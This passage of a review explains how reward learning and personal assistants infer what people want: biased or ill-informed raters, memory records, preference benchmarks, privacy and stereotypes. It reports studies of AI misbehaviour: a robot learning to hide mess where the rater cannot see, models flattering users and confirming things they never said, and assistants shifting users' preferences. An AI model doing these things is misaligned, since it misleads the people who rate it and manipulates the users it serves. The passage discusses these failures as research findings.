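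To test whether such beliefs affect real ratings, they recruited 259 people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. One video in each pair showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

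People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study shows that beliefs about an agent's ability can shift ratings, but it does not show how wrong raters' beliefs usually are.

In a separate simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and a fixed share of its moves were random. When none were random, training on the preferences of a rater who knew this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for a rater who thought half would be. When half were random, the return was −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected none. But when 10 per cent were random, the return was higher with a rater who expected none (3.11) than with one who knew the true rate (1.47).

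Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the agent's current behaviour before asking for their preferences, and repeating this throughout training. This corrects the rater's belief, so developers don't have to estimate it. In the tidying robot example, developers could open the cupboards in a random sample of recent rooms and show the rater what was inside. Showing her only the tidy cupboards would make her ratings worse.

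### A different β for each comparison

Raters also make mistakes when they have all the relevant information. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who was concerned about discrimination. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes giving such answers less weight through the rationality parameter:

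β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice. β falls to one half when D reaches the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. D depends on both the question and the rater's answer, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β.

The size of the difference in β matters. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. The reward model will favour the correct answer only if that rater's β is more than three times the others'. With θ = 0.5 and D values of 0.8 for the biased choices and 0.2 for the correct one, k = 10 gives β values of 0.05 and 0.95, so the reward model favours the correct answer. With k = 2 they are 0.35 and 0.65, and the reward model still learns the bias.

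The main experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 cognitive biases. The raters were simulated, and by default they preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The table shows how often the language model Mistral 7B answered held-out questions correctly after training. Without this training, it answered 42.4 per cent correctly.

| Biased to correct choices in training | Fixed β = 1 | β varied by response |
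|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as β = 1 at a ratio of 3 to 1. The method had little effect on a general test of truthfulness, where the score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.5 percentage points.

These gains depend on whether the judging model recognises the bias. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that it identified less than 55 per cent of the time. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the judge's systematic errors. But many of the preferences that RLHF is meant to learn, such as which of two poems is better,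 have no correct answer to calibrate against. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model decide which of people's choices to discount risks paternalism.

Lowering β doesn't help with the hidden mess, because the rater consistently scores a tidy-looking room 3 points above a half-tidy one. Halving the assumed β for that comparison would double the inferred gap to 6 points, giving the robot even more reason to hide mess in the cupboard.

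### Finding out what the rater believes

All of these methods need information about the rater that her ratings don't supply. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How small the error in beliefs must be depends on how much the rater's beliefs differ between observations. In the table, the developers assume that her belief about clear photographs is 69 per cent when it is really 75, but they are right about the blurred ones.

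| Rater's true belief, clear and blurred | Belief the developers assume | Inferred value of a tidy room | Inferred value of a hidden mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 69% and 25% | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| 75% and 70% | 69% and 70% | −4.4 | 35.6 |

The error hardly matters in the first row. In the second row, blurring barely changes the rater's belief, so the two equations are almost the same. An error of 6 percentage points then makes a hidden mess look far better than a tidy room.

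More ratings wouldn't correct this. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a related problem in which the learning system, rather than the rater, has to estimate what it can't see. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks with more comparisons and another, due to the system's inaccurate model of the world, that doesn't.

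Watching what people do may not reveal their beliefs either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who learns by trial which of several options works best, while an observer sees only her choices. If the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, options that work 40 and 60 per cent of the time seem to her to work 70 and 80 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really worked 70 and 80 per cent of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the observer cannot tell the two users apart, however many choices each makes.

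An observer who can intervene has a better chance of telling a biased user from an unbiased one. If the observer makes one option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up. A user with strong confirmation bias, who reads failures as successes when she already trusts an option, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough forced failures can separate these two users almost perfectly if the user trusts the option strongly enough at the start. The test doesn't work for every bias, because someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased person does. Testing also makes the user experience real failures.

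Developers could ask raters directly what they think happened, but the answers may not be stable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) draws on research into choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the one they rejected. RLHF annotators also failed to notice when their preferences were swapped, and reward models trained on the resulting labels showed no visible change on standard quality measures.

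The most direct check is to let the rater see everything in some cases. Suppose that, with the cupboard doors open, she gives a room 10 if the cupboards are tidy and 2 if they are messy. If she then gives 8 to a room with closed doors, this implies she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the cupboards are tidy, and the developers can use that figure to interpret her ratings of photographs. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive complete observations with cheap partial ones, though they don't test it. This works only if the rater understands what she is shown. She may see every line of a long mathematical proof or a large program and still not find the mistake.

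## Language-model assistants and their users

Developers can question a rater or show her more of what happened, but an assistant in daily use has to learn about its user mostly from what she asks it to do. In an example from Mirsky and colleagues, an assistant has to fit a user's work, family and own activities into a busy week. She states some of her preferences, and the assistant has to infer the rest from past interactions. It also has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints, notice when her priorities change, and decide when to ask her.

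A user who turned down three evening meetings last month may want her evenings free in general, or she may have been driving a child to rehearsals that have now ended. Either would explain the refusals, but only the first is a reason to keep this week's evenings clear.

### Where the model of the user resides

The simplest way for an assistant to model the user is to rely on the conversation history. The assistant receives the whole history with each new request and works out again what matters. This keeps all the evidence, but the history keeps growing, and nothing in it marks which statements still hold.

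Memory systems store extracts, such as facts, notes or summaries, and many retrieve the ones that resemble the current request. For example, a system may retrieve a note that a user declined a 7 pm call but not the reason.

An explicit record contains conclusions about the user. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each conclusion four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. A claim can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. For example, an assistant might record that a user keeps evenings free during rehearsals, citing three meetings the user declined in October, and mark the claim as superseded when the preference changes.

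The neural network may also represent the user in its internal activity, without anyone having written that representation. It might represent her as a beginner or as ill, and adjust its answers accordingly. She can't read or correct this the way she could a note. An assistant may use all of these at once, so deleting a stored note doesn't remove the same fact from a conversation still in the model's context.

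### A change of mind or an exception

Lu and colleagues describe how an ideal assistant would keep up with a changing preference. In a simplified form, the rule is

new belief(z) ∝ P(observation | z) × Σ P(z | z′) × old belief(z′)

Here z is what the user wants now, z′ is what she wanted before, and P(z | z′) is the probability that her preference has changed from z′ to z. The sum runs over everything she might have wanted before, and the rest of the formula is Bayes' rule.

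Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the user avoids evening meetings. Someone who avoids them accepts one with probability 0.2, and someone who doesn't mind them accepts with probability 0.8. The user then accepts one evening meeting a month for two months.

| | Probability that she avoids evenings, if preferences never change | The same, if they have a 10% chance of reversing each month |
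|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After accepting one meeting | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| After accepting a second | 0.54 | 0.26 |

An assistant that assumes her preferences don't change still rates it more likely than not that she avoids evenings, while one that allows for change now gives this a low probability. Both could be wrong if she was preparing a product launch in those months. If the launch meant she would accept with probability 0.8 whatever she preferred, her acceptances are no evidence about her lasting preference. The scope field is meant for such cases.

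Lu and colleagues' system trains a language model to write the records directly, without calculating these probabilities. *MemBubble* (2026), which draws on memories extracted from real conversations with chatbots, gives a language model a checklist for the same judgement. Under the checklist, stable preferences exclude passing moods and physical states, one-off requests for help, facts about the user's background, and wishes about tone or length. This filters out clear cases but can't settle why she declined those three meetings, so the assistant may have to ask.

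### Whether language models expect people to be too rational

An assistant needs a forward model of how people choose to interpret a user's past choices. Language models have one only implicitly. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured its accuracy by asking five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 pairs of gambles. A typical pair might offer $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10.

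Liu and colleagues asked language models to predict which gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of taking the higher average payoff and at 0.61 with people's actual choices. Those choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule. Reasoning made GPT-4 Turbo slightly better at ranking gambles by popularity, but its average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. With reasoning, it predicted that everyone would choose the same gamble, whereas people were often split. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those answers were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were.

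They then asked the models to infer what people liked from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's own, because people also expect others to choose rationally. A test that compares an assistant with human observers, as the food-truck experiments did, would therefore miss the error of assuming that people choose rationally. If a user keeps postponing her tax return, both the assistant and a friend might conclude that she doesn't much care about it, when she does care but keeps giving in to easier tasks.

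Studies of newer models have mostly examined what the models themselves choose, not what they expect people to choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models choose almost like a rational, risk-neutral decision maker. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become more advanced, their answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences but are often rational in tasks about beliefs.

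In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models that role-played a participant gave much the same rational answers as models that predicted one. The 2026 results therefore suggest that current reasoning models may still predict that people will act more rationally than they do, but only rerunning the prediction task with these models could confirm this.

### Training on human choices

A developer could correct the forward model by training it on what people actually do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language. The resulting model was better than existing cognitive models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It also predicted choices well when the experiments were changed, for example by giving them a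 new cover story.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but dispute that it is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching human results does not show that a system works as people do.

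Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that claims that a model predicts a decision, supplies a plausible reason for it, or explains it each need their own evidence. To claim an explanation, researchers should specify what it is meant to get right, such as how strongly a person dislikes losses. They should then show that a model that only predicts well and gives plausible reasons would fail the same test. For example, they could test a claim about losses by describing the same outcomes as gains.

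An assistant that only fills in a user's calendar can simply predict that she will skip the gym on Thursday, but to help her go, it needs to know why she would skip it. Centaur was trained on data from participants in laboratory tasks, so an assistant would still have to learn how its own user differs from them.

### The same choice for different reasons

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested the reasons behind models' choices more directly. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of products such as jam. A sentence beforehand suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. According to a theory of human choice by Bordalo and colleagues, people value each option at

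(weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

and the idea of a treat raises the weight on quality relative to the weight on price.

All twelve models chose the premium version more often after the treat sentence than after the routine one, on average more than twice as often. This resembles human behaviour, but a model could also produce it by adding a fixed bonus to every premium product, without giving quality more weight. Suppose the premium jam is 2 points better and 3 points more expensive. A buyer who normally gives quality and price a weight of 1 each rejects it. If the treat sentence doubles her weight on quality, she buys it, since 4 is more than 3. A model that adds 2 points to anything premium buys it too. If another premium jam is 4 points better and 7 points more expensive, the buyer still buys it (8 against 7), but the model doesn't (6 against 7).

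Sun and colleagues therefore varied price and quality separately. This analysis was possible for ten of the models. The treat sentence made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and sentence type. In 12 per cent, it made the model more sensitive to price and less sensitive to quality. The study compared the models with a theory of human choice, not with people who took the same test, so its conclusions depend on that theory being right.

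An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared five models with 360 human participants on three standard tasks. In one task, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and raised their bets as it became more lopsided. The models adjusted much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 per cent of their points at every split. Most of the models scored at least as well as people. But an assistant that planned a user's week based on what it would choose in her place could leave her with far less slack than she would want.

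### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, separately measured how well language models can say what a person knows and how well they can use that to predict what the person will do. For example, if a user's colleague hasn't seen the message that moved Tuesday's meeting to another room, an assistant may correctly say that he doesn't know about the change but still expect him to go to the new room.

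On the SimpleToM benchmark, the small model Llama-3.1-8B identified people's mental states correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and the model was systematically wrong. When the prompt included a reminder of the person's mental state, the behaviour score rose to 63.2 per cent. Brief extra training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7 per cent. The model could therefore often predict behaviour from a person's mental state, but didn't do so without a reminder or extra training.

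The remedies don't work equally well for every ability. Showing the model related questions with their answers raised its score for behaviour to 66.0 per cent, but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B was better at reasoning about how mental states change than at identifying them. All three models in the study were small, and the leading models may have a smaller gap. An assistant's developer should still test both abilities, because a high average can include a low score on the ability needed to plan a week.

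### Preferences that the user never states

Several benchmarks test whether models pick up preferences over long interactions. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each. Ten of these appear in the user's conversations, in forms ranging from a plain statement to remarks scattered over several sessions. The model has to infer the other three. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want natural cleaning products. Unrelated conversations pad the history to up to 247,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

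The seven models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse as the history grew longer and the preferences less explicit. They did worse still when they had to apply a preference to a new situation. The models scored well when they chose among four answers, but much closer to chance when they had to judge whether a single answer suited the user. Guo and colleagues suspect that the right answer often stands out from the other three, so a model can pick it without knowing anything about the user.

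*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) covers 1,000 synthetic users and more than 20,000 preferences, many of which appear only indirectly in ordinary requests for writing help or translation. Leading models at the time struggled with these, and their reasoning ability mattered more than their ability to handle long texts. *EvoArena* (2026) extends *PersonaMem-v2* with preferences that change over time and appear only in what users choose, repeatedly ask for or avoid.

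*UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to act on users' requests. The ten user profiles come from real interactions with identifying details removed, and the requests leave out details such as a budget or preferred hotel style. The people and programs that prepared the correct actions could see the profile, but the model sees only the history. It must decide whether to infer the missing details or ask for them, then call the right software tools with the right settings. The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

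| Model | Matched the correct actions | Completed the task in some acceptable way | Matched when the request lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.4% | 69.7% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.5% | 72.6% | 32.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.7% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.0% | 64.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 67.7% | 42.2% |

The models often booked a hotel, but not the one the user would have wanted. GPT-5.4 was the best of the nine models at handling missing information but did poorly overall, so knowing when to ask is partly a separate skill. A longer history didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4's score fell from 52 per cent in the first third of the interactions to 31 per cent in the last, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 30 to 45 per cent. On a small extra test with changing preferences, three models scored between 30 and 49 per cent.

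The first column is a strict measure because it usually accepts only one sequence of actions, so some of the mismatches may have suited the user just as well. But when Yin and colleagues reviewed the failures, slight departures from the user's preferences accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of any model's score, while major departures accounted for 28.8 to 65.5 points.

### Whether an explicit record helps

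In Lu and colleagues' system, a small language model reads the user's history and current request and writes the relevant records, which a larger model uses to answer or act. Lu and colleagues tested these records on *PersonaMem-v2* and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026). In *VitaBench 2.0*, an agent orders deliveries, arranges shop purchases and books travel for 56 users. People wrote these users' profiles by hand because language models alone tend to invent biased or unrealistic ones.

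On the multiple-choice questions in *PersonaMem-v2*, the larger model (Qwen3.5) answered 44.6 per cent correctly with no information about the user, 53.7 per cent with the records and 56.9 per cent with the full history. The best competing memory system reached 48.9 per cent. The full history didn't help with open-ended answers, where the quality score was 0.26 without it, 0.23 with it and 0.33 with the records. Lu and colleagues suggest that the history helps on multiple-choice questions because the answer options indicate which part of it is relevant.

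The agent attempted each of 771 tasks on *VitaBench 2.0* four times. The table gives the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

| What the agent knew about the user | Average, Qwen3.5 | All four, Qwen3.5 | Average, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 2% | 0.08 | 1% |
| The full history | 0.34 | 13% | 0.31 | 11% |
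| Records with evidence, scope and status | 0.33 | 13% | 0.36 | 13% |
| Plain notes without those fields | 0.33 | 17% | 0.33 | 14% |
| A profile of the user's true preferences | 0.33 | 12% | 0.38 | 16% |

These results are good evidence for personal inference, since agents given information about the user scored about four times as high as agents given none. They are weaker evidence for the structured record. Plain notes from a similarly trained writer did about as well on average with one agent, slightly worse with the other, and succeeded more consistently with both. On *PersonaMem-v2*, the extra fields added less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Choosing relevant information mattered far more, as accuracy fell from 53.7 to about 40 per cent when the writer received an unrelated request. Even with a correct profile, the agents earned only about a third of the available score, so carrying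 out the task accounts for much of the difficulty.

A user can read a record and see where the assistant has misunderstood her, even if the record's structure adds little to accuracy. In Lu and colleagues' system, though, editing the record wouldn't be enough to fix the mistake, because the writer produces new records whenever the history or the request changes. She would have to put her correction in the history.

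### Letting the user correct the model

*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning assistant that lets users edit its model of them. The assistant extracts beliefs, facts, preferences and constraints from the conversation and draws them as a graph, with arrows that show what depends on what. If someone says she usually wants a cheap hotel but would pay more for verified reviews, the graph shows that one preference depends on the other, whereas a flat list would contain two conflicting preferences. In the busy week, "keep evenings free" would depend on "rehearsals", so if the user deleted the rehearsals, the assistant could reconsider whether to keep the evenings free.

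The assistant asks about an item only if its score passes a threshold:

score = a × uncertainty + b × centrality + c × (1 − evidence) + d × risk

Centrality measures how much else depends on the item, evidence is how well the conversation supports it, and risk is the danger of carrying it over wrongly from another task. The weights a to d are fixed. The assistant asks at most one such question per turn and treats the remaining doubtful items as provisional. It can add its own suggestions to the draft plan immediately, but it adds only what the user has confirmed to the model of her.

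Twelve people tried both this system and an ordinary chat assistant. With the graph, they could revise their reasoning in a more targeted way, and they reported more trust and control. The study was small, and reports of trust and control don't show whether the plans suited people better. A user might also trust a wrong graph because it looks orderly.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes extending such control to the network's internal representations. In its example, a user asks why her assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. A tool called Latent Mirror might reveal that the model has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she once mentioned, show her the passage responsible, and let her suppress the inference. The tool would have to interpret the network's activity correctly, or it would give her a false account of what the assistant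 assumes.

### Privacy, stereotypes and flattery

Latent Mirror's example is close to what users already complain about. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found chatbot memories inaccurate, had little say over what the system stored, and wanted to know when a memory had influenced an answer. They were especially troubled when the chatbot inferred information they had never provided, such as their location or daily habits. This is a problem for the whole approach, because an assistant that scores well on unstated preferences is good at this kind of inference. It could reduce the problem by inferring only what the current task needs and asking before it uses anything sensitive.

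An assistant that knows little about a user may fall back on what it associates with people like her. Yin and colleagues warn that this can reinforce stereotypes. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, object to systems that assign each user a fixed culture, since people draw on several cultures and adjust to the situation. Their system, DyCAC, describes a user's style of communication with a changing mixture of country profiles and then blends in what it observes directly:

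profile = (1 − λ) × average of country profiles + λ × observed style

Suppose the mixture gives a user 60 out of 100 for individualism, but her own messages suggest 20. With λ = 0.5 the assistant would use 40, and with λ = 1 it would ignore the countries and use 20. In role-played conversations between language models, DyCAC scored 3.80 on a combined measure of social skill, compared with 3.56 for the same model without it and 3.75 for the best alternative. These scores don't show whether DyCAC stereotypes people less, and it still starts from national averages.

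There is more direct evidence on flattery, or sycophancy, which researchers define as a model agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models read the plain chat history. The step that extracts memories was a major cause. One proposed remedy is to include the assistant's own messages, presumably because a memory that keeps only the user's claims loses the assistant's corrections. In the busy week, the assistant might remember that the user says she can write a talk in an hour, but not that the last one took her a day.

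Information about the user makes some models more sycophantic, but not all. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user profiles generally increased agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, which may have been too poor at building profiles for them to have an effect. Information about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a useful control, in which the model receives either the user's own description or that of a very different person. If both increase agreement equally, the model is responding to the presence of a profile rather than to information about this particular user.

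*OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes agreement with false facts, agreement with exaggerated value claims, and agreement that the user said something she never said. The last kind is especially harmful in an assistant that plans from memory, because a false memory it has confirmed can affect every later schedule. An assistant can avoid these kinds of agreement and still use what it knows about a user. For example, it can use her preferences to decide when to schedule the talk and also tell her that an hour won't be enough.

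### When the assistant changes what the user wants

In the updating rule given earlier, P(z | z′) allows the user's preferences to change, but not in response to the assistant's actions. To include the assistant's influence, this term has to become P(z | z′, a), where a is the assistant's action. The assistant is then estimating preferences that it also helps to determine.

Suppose the user sings in a choir on Thursdays, and the assistant can either keep that evening free or fill it with work. In January, she assigns a value of 6 to an evening at the choir and 4 to an evening of work. If the assistant keeps scheduling work, by June she has lost touch with the choir and become absorbed in a project, so she now assigns 7 to work and 3 to the choir. If it keeps Thursdays free, her preferences stay the same.

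| What the assistant schedules | Value by her January preferences | Value by her June preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Choir | 6 | 6 |
| Work | 4 | 7 |

The assistant should protect time for the choir if it follows her January preferences, but schedule work if it follows the preferences she will have in June. If it had predicted in January that she would come to prefer work, and scheduled her evenings accordingly, the prediction would have come true, but that would not be evidence that the assistant had served her well.

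An assistant that counts only the user's present preferences can't help her acquire a taste for running, even if she asks it to, while one that counts only her later preferences does best by making her easy to please. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes judging how her preferences develop instead of choosing one moment. Under this proposal, changes should be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. The paper also distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and her deeper values. On this view, the user's growing wish to work on Thursdays would be a warning sign if she still thought of herself as a singer.

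An assistant influences a user even when it only asks what she wants, because questions affect preferences too. Kanwal and Tran cite a well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. "Shall I protect your choir evening?" and "Shall I free up Thursday for the project?" may likewise get different answers. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preference was already weak. An assistant's suggestions may therefore influence the user most when she is least sure what she wants.

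The assistant could test whether it has changed her preferences by leaving Thursdays unscheduled in some randomly chosen weeks and seeing what she does with them. Whether she endorses the change is harder to establish, because by June she may sincerely approve of a life the assistant steered her into. A record that marks old preferences as superseded instead of deleting them, as Lu and colleagues' format does, would at least let her compare what she wants in June with what she told the assistant in January.
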